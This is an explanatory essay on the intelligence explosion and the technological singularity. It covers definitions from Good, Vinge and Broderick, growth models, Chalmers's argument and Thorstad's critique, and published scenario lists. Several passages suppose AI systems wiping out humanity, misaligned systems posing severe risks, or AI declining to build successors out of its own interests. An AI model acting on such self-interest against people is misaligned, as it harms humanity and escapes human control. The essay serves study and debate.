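# Will there be an intelligence explosion? The scenarios for a technological singularity and the alternatives to it

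## Singularity, intelligence explosion, Spike, and the futures set against them

A technological singularity, as most people who study it use the term, is a point at which superhuman intelligence makes the future unpredictable to humans. An intelligence explosion is one way of reaching that point. In it, AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones, at an accelerating rate. The Spike is the Australian writer Damien Broderick's name for the singularity, which he pictures as a curve of technological change that turns nearly vertical. People use the three terms interchangeably, often harmlessly, but "singularity" describes a limit on foresight, "intelligence explosion" a causal loop, and "Spike" the shape of a curve. A future can have any one of these without the other two.

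Futurists have proposed several alternatives to the runaway. In a stall, AI progress levels off below, at or somewhat above human ability. In slow change, AI becomes powerful but still takes decades to transform the economy and society. In a steady state, growth continues at about its present rate, or technology settles at a lasting level. In a collapse, civilisation loses most of its people and technology, once or repeatedly, or ends altogether. In a deliberate halt, people stop or greatly slow AI development by choice, law or force. Lists of such futures have appeared at intervals since 2000. They overlap a good deal but are based on different ideas of what a "kind of future" is.

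### Where the words come from

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965, begins with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Good defined this as a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". Because designing machines is one of these activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He added that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep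 it under control.

Good's definition sets a level of ability and describes a loop, but he did not state how much better each machine would be than its predecessor, or how long each would take to design. These details matter because, as the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), positive feedback alone does not guarantee an explosion. If researchers pick the easiest improvements first, every later one needs more intelligence and labour.

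The term "singularity" is older and was at first vaguer. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, narrowed the term in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993). He thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, but he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

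Vinge based his expectation of a break on an analogy with animals and humans. Animals adapt and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection can work. Humans run "what if" experiments in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations much faster still would leave humans roughly as far behind as humans left the animals, and humans could no longer use their models of the world to predict what came next. In a later talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) wrote that events beyond the singularity are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm. He added that, almost by definition, this makes long-term thinking impractical in any future that contains a singularity. He had first seen the effect in his own field, where writers of "hard" science fiction found that their most careful extrapolations led, quite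 soon, to something they could not describe.

This definition does not require AI to build AI. Vinge listed four ways to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. The definition also does not specify a speed. In slides for a computing conference, Vinge (2005) distinguished a hard takeoff, which lasts hours or days, from a soft takeoff, which takes years and might leave time to plan. "Takeoff" has since become the usual word for the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it.

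In the same slides, Vinge explained his use of the word "singularity". He took from mathematics the sense of a place where the rules change profoundly, and from physics the sense of a region about which an outside observer can know less. In mathematics a singularity is often a point where some quantity becomes infinite, but Vinge wrote that his was "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite".

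Broderick took the graph more literally. In *The Spike* (1997), he imagined a graph of technological change over time that curves upward towards an asymptote, a vertical line at a definite date that the curve approaches but never crosses. Vinge's singularity needs no asymptote. A century of fast but steady progress would count as a singularity in his sense if it ended in a superhuman mind, but it would not be a Spike.

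### Two kinds of growth

Whether a growth curve has a vertical asymptote depends on how its doubling time changes. Under exponential growth the doubling time is constant, so the quantity gets very large but is finite at every date. Under hyperbolic growth each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the periods shrink fast enough that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

Let *x* be the level of technology, and suppose it grows at the rate *dx/dt* = *kx^p*, where *k* is a positive constant and *p* measures how strongly the present level feeds back into further growth. If *p* = 1, growth is exponential. If *p* is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic and *x* reaches infinity at a finite date. If *p* is less than 1, *x* still rises without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last. A feedback loop can therefore produce any of these three patterns. For *p* = 2,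 *k* = 0.1 per year and a starting level of 1, the solution is *x* = 10/(10 − *t*). The right-hand column below shows this solution, and the middle column shows an exponential chosen to match it at year 5.

| Year | Exponential: doubles every 5 years | Hyperbolic: each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 7.5 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
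| 8.75 | 3.4 | 8.0 |
| 9.5 | 3.7 | 20 |
| 9.9 | 3.9 | 100 |
| 10 | 4.0 | infinite |

For the first five years, an observer with slightly noisy data could hardly tell the columns apart, and the exponential is a little ahead. The difference appears late and suddenly. No physical quantity becomes infinite, so if a hyperbolic curve fits the past, the process behind it must change before the critical date, perhaps because it runs short of energy, chips or useful ideas.

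Shrinking doubling times also do not guarantee that growth reaches infinity by a finite date. If the first doubling takes 5 years and later ones take a half, a third, a quarter of that time and so on, the total time grows without limit, so infinity is never reached. If each doubling instead takes the same fraction of the time the previous one took, the total time is finite, and growth reaches infinity at a definite date.

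*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, uses a rule of this second sort in a scenario called Progress Accelerates. The scenario extrapolates the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can finish with a 50% success rate, and assumes that each doubling comes 10% faster than the one before. If this means that each doubling takes nine-tenths as long as the last, and the first takes, for illustration, seven months, then ten doublings, a factor of about a thousand, take 46 months. At a constant pace they would take 70 months, by which point the accelerating rule gives an infinite task length. Hobbs and colleagues do not extrapolate that far, and they report the larger results only as "more than a month".

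Writers on the subject often use "exponential" loosely. In 1993 Vinge called the singularity an "exponential runaway", but in the same passage he expected ever more intelligent entities on ever shorter time scales, which is closer to the hyperbolic pattern. The inventor Ray Kurzweil does mean exponentials. Bostrom reports that Kurzweil plots performance in computing, communications and biotechnology, finds a short and steady doubling time in each, and infers a singularity around 2045. Kurzweil's version is a steadily accelerating advance in technology generally, whereas Vinge's could arrive practically overnight. But an exponential curve has no special date, and its apparent "knee" moves when someone rescales the vertical axis. If 2045 is special, it is because the trend crosses some threshold then, such as parity with human brains, and that threshold has to be justified separately.

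### A hard case

An intelligence explosion and a singularity are distinct by definition, though they are harder to separate in real events. An explosion could happen without a singularity if a loop of self-improving AI accelerated for a year and then faded while people could still follow what it was doing. Biologists could also bring about a singularity without an explosion by producing superhuman minds with no AI designing anything.

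In November 2026, the economist Noah Smith wrote on his blog Noahpinion that in about three years AI had gone from failing at addition to solving problems too hard for all human mathematicians combined, yet nobody counts this as an intelligence explosion. He had just quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who said that models in 2023 could not reliably add four-digit numbers and that one had now taken 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. Smith's phrase about all mathematicians combined is generous, but if even the leap he describes does not qualify, it is unclear what would.

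By Good's definition, the three-year leap in mathematics was fairly clearly not an intelligence explosion. His machine surpasses people at all intellectual activities, and mathematics is only one of them. His loop also requires machines to do the designing, but people at AI companies, with steeply rising budgets for computing power, did much of the work behind the leap. Progress that comes from ever more people and chips is not an explosion, however fast it is. Still, AI may already be speeding up its own development. Smith reports that METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, guesses that AI itself accounts for most of a recent acceleration at the AI company Anthropic. Outsiders cannot check the data behind this guess. If it is right, Good's loop began during those three years, though the machine he described does not yet exist.

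Vinge's definition leads to the same conclusion for a different reason. It requires creatures that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension, and a future that humans cannot model. In late 2026 people were still modelling it, with some success. Smith himself observes that everyone in the debate agrees that AI capabilities are improving at a steady, rapid rate, and he illustrates this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. If people can extend last year's trend and be roughly right, the future is not as unpredictable as Vinge's definition requires, even if the resulting capabilities are astonishing.

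The Spike is a problematic concept because whether progress looks "nearly vertical" depends on the measure. The share of hard mathematical problems that the best AI can solve stays near zero for years and then shoots up, while Epoch's composite score rises steadily over the same three years. Both graphs are accurate, so anyone who claims or denies a Spike must first name the measure.

Smith concludes that it is not obvious that an explosion would be more dangerous than the rapid, non-explosive progress already under way, or even distinguishable from it. He has a point about speed, since neither Good's loop nor Vinge's horizon specifies a minimum rate, and a slow explosion could well produce less change in three years than the fast ordinary progress he describes. But the distinction still affects what we should expect next. Progress driven by human effort and purchased computing power slows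 when either is in short supply, whereas if the systems themselves increasingly drive it, last year's rate of progress will underestimate next year's.

Smith also uses the word in his own sense. He argues that a technology usually reaches a threshold where it becomes worth adopting, quickly raises productivity in one place, and then stops raising it. He calls these episodes little "local Singularities". Because each steep rise ends, it resembles Broderick's curve only briefly and does not resemble Vinge's horizon.

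### The published lists

Broderick's essay *Tearing Toward the Spike* (2000) gives an early and fairly full list of possible futures. Most of its headings describe futures without a Spike. A catastrophe may prevent it, little may ever change again, or change may continue slowly. Computers may reach the scale of the human mind and then stall, or resources may run down and pollution build up until civilisation declines. The essay then lists routes to a Spike: self-improving AI, enhancement of human minds, the copying of minds into computers, networks that make groups of people cleverer, molecular manufacturing and biotechnology.

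The catalogue first divides futures by whether a Spike happens, which covers every possibility. It then sorts them mainly by cause, so its categories can overlap when causes act together. For example, an economy short of resources may also have AI that has stalled at human scale, perhaps because nobody can afford the next machine. The catalogue has no separate heading for a deliberate halt.

Vinge, who thought the singularity the likeliest future short of disaster, twice drew up lists of what else might happen. In 2005 he advised his audience not to buy any single grand projection and offered four scenarios that marked out some extremes. He derived three of them by asking what can become of exponential growth in computer hardware:

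- The growth may end in a crash, and then "The Machines Stop".
- It may level off, and then programmers live with "Legacy Software Forever".
- It may continue at least long enough to produce humanity's successors, which is the singularity.

His fourth scenario, Ubiquitous Law Enforcement, matches none of the curves. It assumes a few more years of better hardware and malignant improvements in software that let governments enforce the law everywhere. Vinge acknowledged that the method "does not cover the space of all surprises".

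In his 2007 talk, Vinge no longer assumed that hardware would keep improving. He described three long histories that all begin with an "Age of Failed Dreams", in which nobody works out how to write the software for real machine intelligence, large projects fail spectacularly and demand for better chips dries up. One is a "Return to MADness", a pun on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can annihilate the other. The others are a Golden Age of peace and general prosperity, and a Wheel of Time in which disasters repeatedly knock civilisation down and it recovers. His diagrams plot technology against population with no time axis, so tens of thousands of years appear as one looping path. The talk says little about human extinction because Vinge was looking for survivable futures without a singularity.

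Bostrom, who took the longest view, sorts futures by the level of technological and economic development that humanity reaches and keeps. His four families are extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. In recurrent collapse, civilisation falls and rebuilds indefinitely without ever advancing far. In a plateau, development stays at about today's level or not radically above it. He uses "posthuman" for a condition in which life has changed fundamentally, for instance in population size, lifespan or people's control over what they sense. This condition does not require directly altering human nature, and he admits that his definition is vague and arbitrary.

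Bostrom treats the singularity as a fast route to posthumanity, not as a separate family of futures. A slower route reaches the same state over a much longer time. He also separates two beliefs that people usually hold together, that the transition will be sudden and that it will come within a few decades. Someone could expect a sudden transition three centuries from now. The choice of route hardly matters when sorting futures by their final state, but it matters a great deal to anyone who must live through the next ten years.

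One family can also turn into another. If each cycle of collapse and recovery carries some chance of extinction or a breakthrough, and that chance does not shrink towards zero too quickly, the cycles eventually end with probability one. A plateau may last longer, since a very stable political system with strong surveillance powers could maintain it. As final states, the four families cover almost all the possibilities. One exception is a collapse that people survive but can never rebuild from. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible example, but says it would count as an existential disaster, a broader category than extinction.

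In *Five Worlds of AI*, a blog post of April 2023, the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak sorted futures differently, first by how much AI changes and then by whether the change is good. They modelled their scheme on a 1995 paper by Russell Impagliazzo, which described five worlds corresponding to possible resolutions of an open question in the theory of computation. In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls, or making AI reliable costs so much that humans remain more cost-effective for most jobs. In Futurama and AI-Dystopia, AI brings a revolution on the scale of the industrial one but remains a tool in human hands. It reduces poverty in Futurama, while in AI-Dystopia it is used for surveillance and enriches a tiny elite. In Singularia and Paperclipalypse, AIs improve themselves at an ever-increasing pace without human data or hardware. The AIs of Singularia behave like benevolent gods, while those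 of Paperclipalypse wipe out humanity from hostility or indifference.

The worlds in each of the last two pairs therefore share a technical forecast and differ only in how good the outcome is. Aaronson and Barak acknowledge that their worlds can mix, follow one another, or miss what happens entirely, whereas Impagliazzo's rested on mathematical conjectures of which only one combination can be true. They add that the same future might be Futurama to some people and AI-Dystopia to others. When the physicist John Preskill asked in the comments where to find the world in which everybody becomes a cyborg, Aaronson answered that it was probably part of Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one regards life as a cyborg as heaven, hell or neither. His answer implies that the worlds classify people's judgements as much as events.

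Governments have lately wanted scenarios with shorter horizons and less godlike AI. Hobbs and colleagues sort theirs by the pace of progress up to 2030. In Progress Stalls, capabilities stay roughly where they were in 2025, and AI does some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much supervision. In Progress Slows, AI is a useful assistant for well-defined tasks that take hours or days. In Progress Continues, it completes many month-long professional projects, as long as the work is purely digital. In Progress Accelerates, it matches or surpasses people on most or all cognitive abilities. Hobbs and colleagues offer fitting historical analogues for the last two scenarios. Continued progress resembles Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power on a chip, and acceleration resembles the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing, which was faster than exponential for two decades.

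Each class has two variants in which some abilities outrun or lag behind the rest, such as a "forgetful" AI that reasons well but cannot durably learn anything new, or a superintelligence that surpasses the human level altogether. Acceleration here could also come from human researchers' new ideas or from larger investments, so it does not imply an intelligence explosion. Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to the classes, say the classes are not exhaustive, and note that one can follow another, such as a plateau after rapid progress to 2027. Their evidence ends in October 2025, so the level at which progress would stall in their scenario is already out of date.

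The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* appeared in June 2026, four months after the OECD paper. It combines six uncertainties (capability, access to models, security, adoption, loss of jobs and cooperation between states) into five scenarios in three groups. In the slowest group, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows but does not stop. Progress continues in Augmented Growth, where humans are largely kept in the loop, and in Transformation Economy, where they are pushed out of it. Take-Off is the only scenario in the third group. Its AI outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, and misaligned systems, which do not act as their makers intend, pose severe risks. The Office warns that the real future will include elements from each scenario. It leaves out any policy intervention by the UK government so that officials can test policies against the scenarios.

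| List | Its classes | Sorts by | Exclusive? | Exhaustive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broderick, 2000 | Catastrophe; nothing changes; slow change; human-scale AI that stalls; resource and pollution decline; routes to a Spike | Cause, after a first split into Spike and no Spike | Only the first split | Only the first split |
| Vinge, 2005 | Machines stop; legacy software; singularity; ubiquitous law enforcement | Shape of the hardware curve, with one political exception | The three curves, over a given period | No, as he says |
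| Vinge, 2007 | Failed Dreams, then MADness, Golden Age or Wheel of Time | Path of technology against population | No; a Golden Age could end in a disaster | No; omits the singularity by design |
| Bostrom | Extinction; recurrent collapse; plateau; posthumanity | Level of development in the long run | Mostly, as final states; a history can pass through several | Nearly |
| Aaronson and Barak | AI-Fizzle; Futurama; AI-Dystopia; Singularia; Paperclipalypse | Size of the change, then value of the outcome | No, as they say | No, as they say |
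| Hobbs and colleagues | Stalls; slows; continues; accelerates | Pace of AI progress to 2030 | Roughly, over a given period | No, as they say |
| Government Office for Science | Slow Burn; Open Frontier; Augmented Growth; Transformation Economy; Take-Off | Pace, then social and political conditions | No, as it says | No, as it says |

### Futures that belong in two boxes

The classifications differ on a scenario in which an AI improves itself rapidly and then kills everyone. In Broderick's catalogue, it is a Spike because of the rapid self-improvement and a catastrophe because of the deaths. Vinge's 2005 list places it under the singularity, where he discusses nightmare versions of takeoff, although the victims would have fared better if the machines had stopped improving. Aaronson and Barak have a separate category for it. Hobbs and colleagues would count it as ordinary accelerating progress,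 since their scale measures capability and not whether anyone survives.

Bostrom's scheme makes it hard to classify a future in which machines kill humanity. He names superintelligent machines among the serious risks of extinction, so this future seems to belong to his first family. But he distinguishes a species that dies out without "any meaningful replacement or continuation" from one that gives way to a successor, and he discusses successors under posthumanity. Whether the machines count as a meaningful replacement depends on what one values in a successor, which cannot be read from a chart of development over time.

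Because these categories overlap, forecasts that use them are hard to combine or compare. If one forecaster puts the chance of a singularity at 30% and the chance of collapse at 20%, the chance of one or the other is 50% only if no future counts as both. Another forecaster with the same expectations might count the AI catastrophe under only one heading and report quite different numbers. Forecasters can avoid this problem by answering three questions separately: what drives the change, what course it takes over time, and how it turns out for people. The AI catastrophe is a self-improvement loop with a near-vertical course that ends in extinction. Singularia differs only in how it turns out for people.

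The first question needs its own answer because a deliberate halt may look exactly like a stall on a graph of capability, with the line rising and then going flat. Bostrom treats a decision to stop as one possible explanation of a plateau, and Aaronson and Barak wonder whether AI could fizzle "by political fiat". But a stall lasts until somebody finds out how to go further, whereas a halt lasts only while everyone capable of going further refrains. Vinge doubted in 1993 that they would, because a law against such machines "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

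## The argument that machine intelligence would run away

Good argues that if people design the first ultraintelligent machine, and that machine is better than people at designing machines, then it can design one better than itself. Its successor can do the same, and if every machine does what it can, the result is an endless series of ever more intelligent machines. The argument is weak on the size of the steps, because intelligence could increase at every step and still never rise far.

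### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument so that an opponent would have to say which part of it was wrong. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

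1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Chalmers deliberately keeps the timing loose, using "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He also adds "absent defeaters" to each premise. A defeater is anything, such as a nuclear war or a ban, that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

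Chalmers has two arguments for human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it, that is, simulate its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The result would count as AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it much faster. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose had argued that no computational machine could reproduce human thought. Chalmers replies that AI need not be a conventional computer, and that if the brain relies on unusual physical processes, engineers may learn to use them too. John Searle had argued that even a perfect imitation of human thought might lack a mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence wholly by behaviour, since a machine that merely seemed to outthink everyone would change the world just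 as much.

The evolutionary argument held up less well in the debate that followed. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that even if intelligence evolves on hardly any planets, anyone who asks how easily it evolves must live on one of them. Our existence is therefore poor evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his 2012 answer to 26 commentators, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation.

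Brain emulation is the method that best supports human-level AI, but it gives the least support to Chalmers's next step, from AI to AI+, or AI above human level. That step relies on what he calls extendible methods, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not extendible, because it creates human-level intelligence but doing it better does not produce geniuses. Emulation has the same defect, since beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Chalmers therefore has to add that fast or numerous emulations would help people find an extendible method.

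The difficulty has largely not arisen for Chalmers. Today's most capable systems come from machine learning, which he had listed among the extendible methods, and they have kept improving as developers refined the algorithms and extended the training. An opponent could still argue that machine learning will stop yielding improvements near the human level, or that humans happen to be close to the limit of possible intelligence. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently hit such a limit.

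The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's loop again, but Chalmers states the assumption that Good left out, which he calls the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its designers, it can design a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. At that rate, intelligence increases a hundredfold within 49 generations. But Good's description of machines that design better machines also fits a series in which each gain is half the last: 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. In that series, intelligence rises with every generation but never gets more than about 21% above the starting level.

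Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for at least one type of system that people can build, not for every possible mind, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. His conclusion doesn't require acceleration either. At one generation a year, 49 generations of steady 10% growth would take about half a century. To reach superintelligence sooner, he separately assumes that AI+ would run on much faster hardware than the human brain. In the extreme case, where the first generation takes two years and each generation also runs twice as fast as the last, infinitely many generations fit into four years. Chalmers expects physical limits to stop this well before then.

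### Whether ability is one scale

All this assumes that intelligence is a single property by which people and machines can be ranked together. The economist Robin Hanson raised an old doubt about this in November 2026 on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He writes that a country might do fairly well if it trained its students only in mathematics and gave the best of them its most important jobs, since people who learn mathematics easily tend to learn other hard things easily. But no country could get rich by training everyone in mathematics and selling mathematical advice to the world, because demand is too small and too little of the skill transfers to other work.

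If intelligence consists of a few general ways of learning to learn, an AI that is brilliant at mathematics and code should soon be brilliant at most other things. Hanson thinks intelligence is more likely to be mainly a large stock of particular skills, each of which someone has to develop. In his view, smarter people mostly have better brain hardware, which lets them apply the same inherited library of skills faster and more reliably. If he is right, a runaway in mathematics and coding would still take decades to spread through the economy.

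Recent experience gives him some support. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos under the name 3Blue1Brown, whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to do anything a human can. Sanderson expected the medal to be just one more benchmark. In *Grant Sanderson*, an interview three years later, Patel conceded that Sanderson had been right. Noah Smith replies in Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* that human ability is uneven too. Chimpanzees have better working memory than people, yet people took over the planet. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a machine must outperform people at everything before it matters, but a gap in ability could still stop the loop if AI research requires the missing ability.

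Chalmers anticipated the doubt about a single scale and offers a version of the argument that does not rely on intelligence. It starts with any capacity G that grows along with the ability to create systems with more G, such as programming skill, and a capacity H that people care about, such as scientific skill. If people can build systems with more G than their own, and large enough gains in G bring gains in H, then, absent defeaters, both explode. G need not bring H directly if it brings the ability to build other systems that have H, as when a superb programmer who is a poor chemist builds a system that excels at chemistry.

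Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, makes essentially this reply to doubts like Hanson's. He says that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot edit his videos, and that current AIs are worse than humans at almost everything. But he expects AI that is good only at AI research to invent better learning methods, and such methods have so far applied widely. Researchers designed the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it also turned out to be good at generating images. They first debugged reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code. Patel and Hanson therefore disagree about whether better general methods are enough, or whether each kind of work also needs its own data and practice. In Patel's examples, methods spread to new fields, but each of those fields already had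 plenty of data.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, objected in 2017 that intelligence depends on its environment. Several of Chalmers's commentators made related points about bodies and culture. Chalmers answers that engineers can supply both, by giving an AI a robotic body and other intelligent systems to interact with, or by simulating a brain's surroundings along with the brain. This addresses the claim that machines cannot have what human intelligence depends on, but leaves open how fast they could improve. Bodies, laboratories and societies respond at their own pace, which limits the speed of any cycle of improvement that depends on them.

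### Better designers against harder problems

Chalmers considered the proportionality thesis the most promising target for an opponent, and was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators concentrated on it. The philosopher David Thorstad did so in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level, but he denies that growth would then accelerate for long enough to take them orders of magnitude beyond it. He considers the claim extraordinary and thinks its supporters owe correspondingly strong evidence.

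Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. US regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept up with Moore's law only by spending far more on research, whose productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it lies in the problems and has little to do with who works on them. But better researchers would also make discoveries faster, and there could be a great many of them. Noahpinion treats the dispute as a race between the rising difficulty of finding new ideas and AI's growing skill at finding them.

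Thorstad also warns of bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest cannot, the whole process can never become more than ten times faster. Patel estimates that each automated researcher, working around the clock at ten times human speed, would do roughly fifty times as much work a week as a person. If people now spend a tenth of their research time waiting for training runs to finish, and AI cannot shorten the wait, research would become only about eight and a half times faster overall. A single bottleneck like this rules out unlimited acceleration but still allows a very large speed-up.

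Chalmers's evidence for proportionality is thin. He remarks that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human was relatively small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average human could design nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, and cannot show what happens after many rounds of improvement. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Both objections seem right. Chalmers can use the version of his argument that leaves out intelligence, but then he needs evidence that Turing's machines were themselves good designers, and it is not obvious that they could design anything.

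Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom is more mixed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom sets the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equal to the design effort applied to it divided by the effort needed for each unit of improvement. He supposes that AI doubles in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant human effort, which means the effort needed per unit falls in inverse proportion to the level already reached. Once the AI supplies the effort, in proportion to its intelligence, growth becomes hyperbolic, with *p* = 2 in the equation given earlier. Thorstad replies that the historical effort was not constant, since chip research rose eighteenfold, and that growth in transistors is not growth in intelligence.

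The rise in effort does little to weaken the argument. Transistor counts grew by a factor of millions over the same decades, so the effort behind each added transistor still fell sharply. If transistors did measure intelligence, correcting for the added effort would lower *p* only from 2 to about 1.8, which still gives an explosion. Thorstad's stronger objection is that transistor counts are a poor measure of intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

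He also cites Thompson and colleagues, who found in 2022 that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. But players measure strength at chess and Go on the Elo scale, where a fixed number of points multiplies the expected odds of winning by a fixed factor, so a linear gain in Elo is an exponential gain in the odds. Chalmers had warned that if the argument works for one measure of intelligence, rescaling that measure, perhaps logarithmically, can almost certainly make the argument fail. For this reason, recent work mostly leaves intelligence aside and measures the returns to research, meaning how the efficiency of AI software changes with research input.

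Thorstad shows that nobody has given good reason to expect proportional gains over dozens of generations, but not where the gains would fade. The claim he disputes is also stronger than Chalmers's conclusion, which requires no acceleration and allows the process to take centuries. Both could be right if returns diminished only after a hundredfold increase in intelligence.

### Whether AI can do what research requires

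A machine could be very good at solving the problems people set it and still be unable to run a research programme. Whether this matters depends on what AI research consists of. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, observes that many of the tasks AI researchers do would take a person only a few hours, and current systems can handle tasks of that length. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, asks readers to assume that much of the work amounts to software engineering.

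Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, makes the boldest case. AI has advanced fastest in the parts of mathematics where people can check the answers, such as proofs and counterexamples. The philosopher Toby Ord had cautioned that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts this but argues that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that the ability matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians value a conjecture mostly for the theory it may provoke, whereas AI companies want to know whether a new training method produces better models, which they can test without a theory. Testing thousands of loosely motivated ideas could therefore be a good way to improve AI, even though it would be a poor way to do mathematics.

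Patel illustrates this with the transformer, which its inventors published in 2017. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier, since many researchers had already identified attention, its central mechanism, as a better way to pass information across long sequences. The example shows that useful ideas can go uncombined for years. It is weaker evidence that a tireless search would have combined the right ones, because in 2015 nobody knew which of many promising ideas those were. A search could try every combination without judging which were promising, but each trial would use computing power that good judgement could save.

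Cindy Wu, whom Patel answers in his later piece, objects that somebody first has to define the measure of success. She thinks most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can improve on without gaming them. Patel replies that researchers already have such measures. One is how well a model predicts text it has not seen in training. Others might be how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Text prediction is the strongest example, because developers rely on it every day. The others are more like exams that a person had to devise, which is close to Wu's point.

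His argument about data is better supported. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. The improvement in data came mainly from better filtering and synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers did this work without expertise in any other field, so an AI with only their skills could plausibly do it too.

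Choosing what to work on is still the ability that automated researchers are most often said to lack. In November 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz reported on his blog thezvi that many people regard "research taste" as the main limit, and that humans remain necessary for now because their ideas are better. The notes to one episode of Patel's own Dwarkesh Podcast list choosing the next question and escaping dead ends among the things automated researchers will struggle with. Taste may be learnable, since the success or failure of a line of research eventually shows whether it was worth pursuing. But such outcomes are far rarer than checked proofs and arrive much later. Patel's comparison is most convincing for the daily work of improving existing methods and least convincing for choosing a new direction.

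### The obstacles and the futures they lead to

Chalmers sorts everything that could prevent an intelligence explosion into three classes. In the first, structural obstacles, no capacity amplifies itself for long. In the second, correlation obstacles, a capacity does amplify itself, but few other capacities grow with it. In the third, manifestation obstacles, the ability exists but goes unused. Most of these obstacles lead to one of the alternative futures.

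| Obstacle | What would happen | Resulting future |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in the space of minds | Nothing much more intelligent than people is possible | Stall near human level |
| Failure of takeoff | Better minds are possible, but people cannot build them | Stall at or below human level |
| Diminishing returns | Each generation improves less than the last | Stall, probably above human level |
| Weak correlation | AI surges at designing AI and at little else | Slow change |
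| Limited resources | Energy, money or chips run short | Stall |
| Disaster | War or an accident destroys the means to continue | Collapse |
| Disinclination | Those who could build better AI do not want to | Deliberate halt |
| Active prevention | Laws, money or force stop those who want to | Deliberate halt |

Chalmers suggests that AI+ systems might themselves decline to create successors, perhaps because they see that it is not in their interests. In that case the machines, rather than humans, would have chosen to stop progress.

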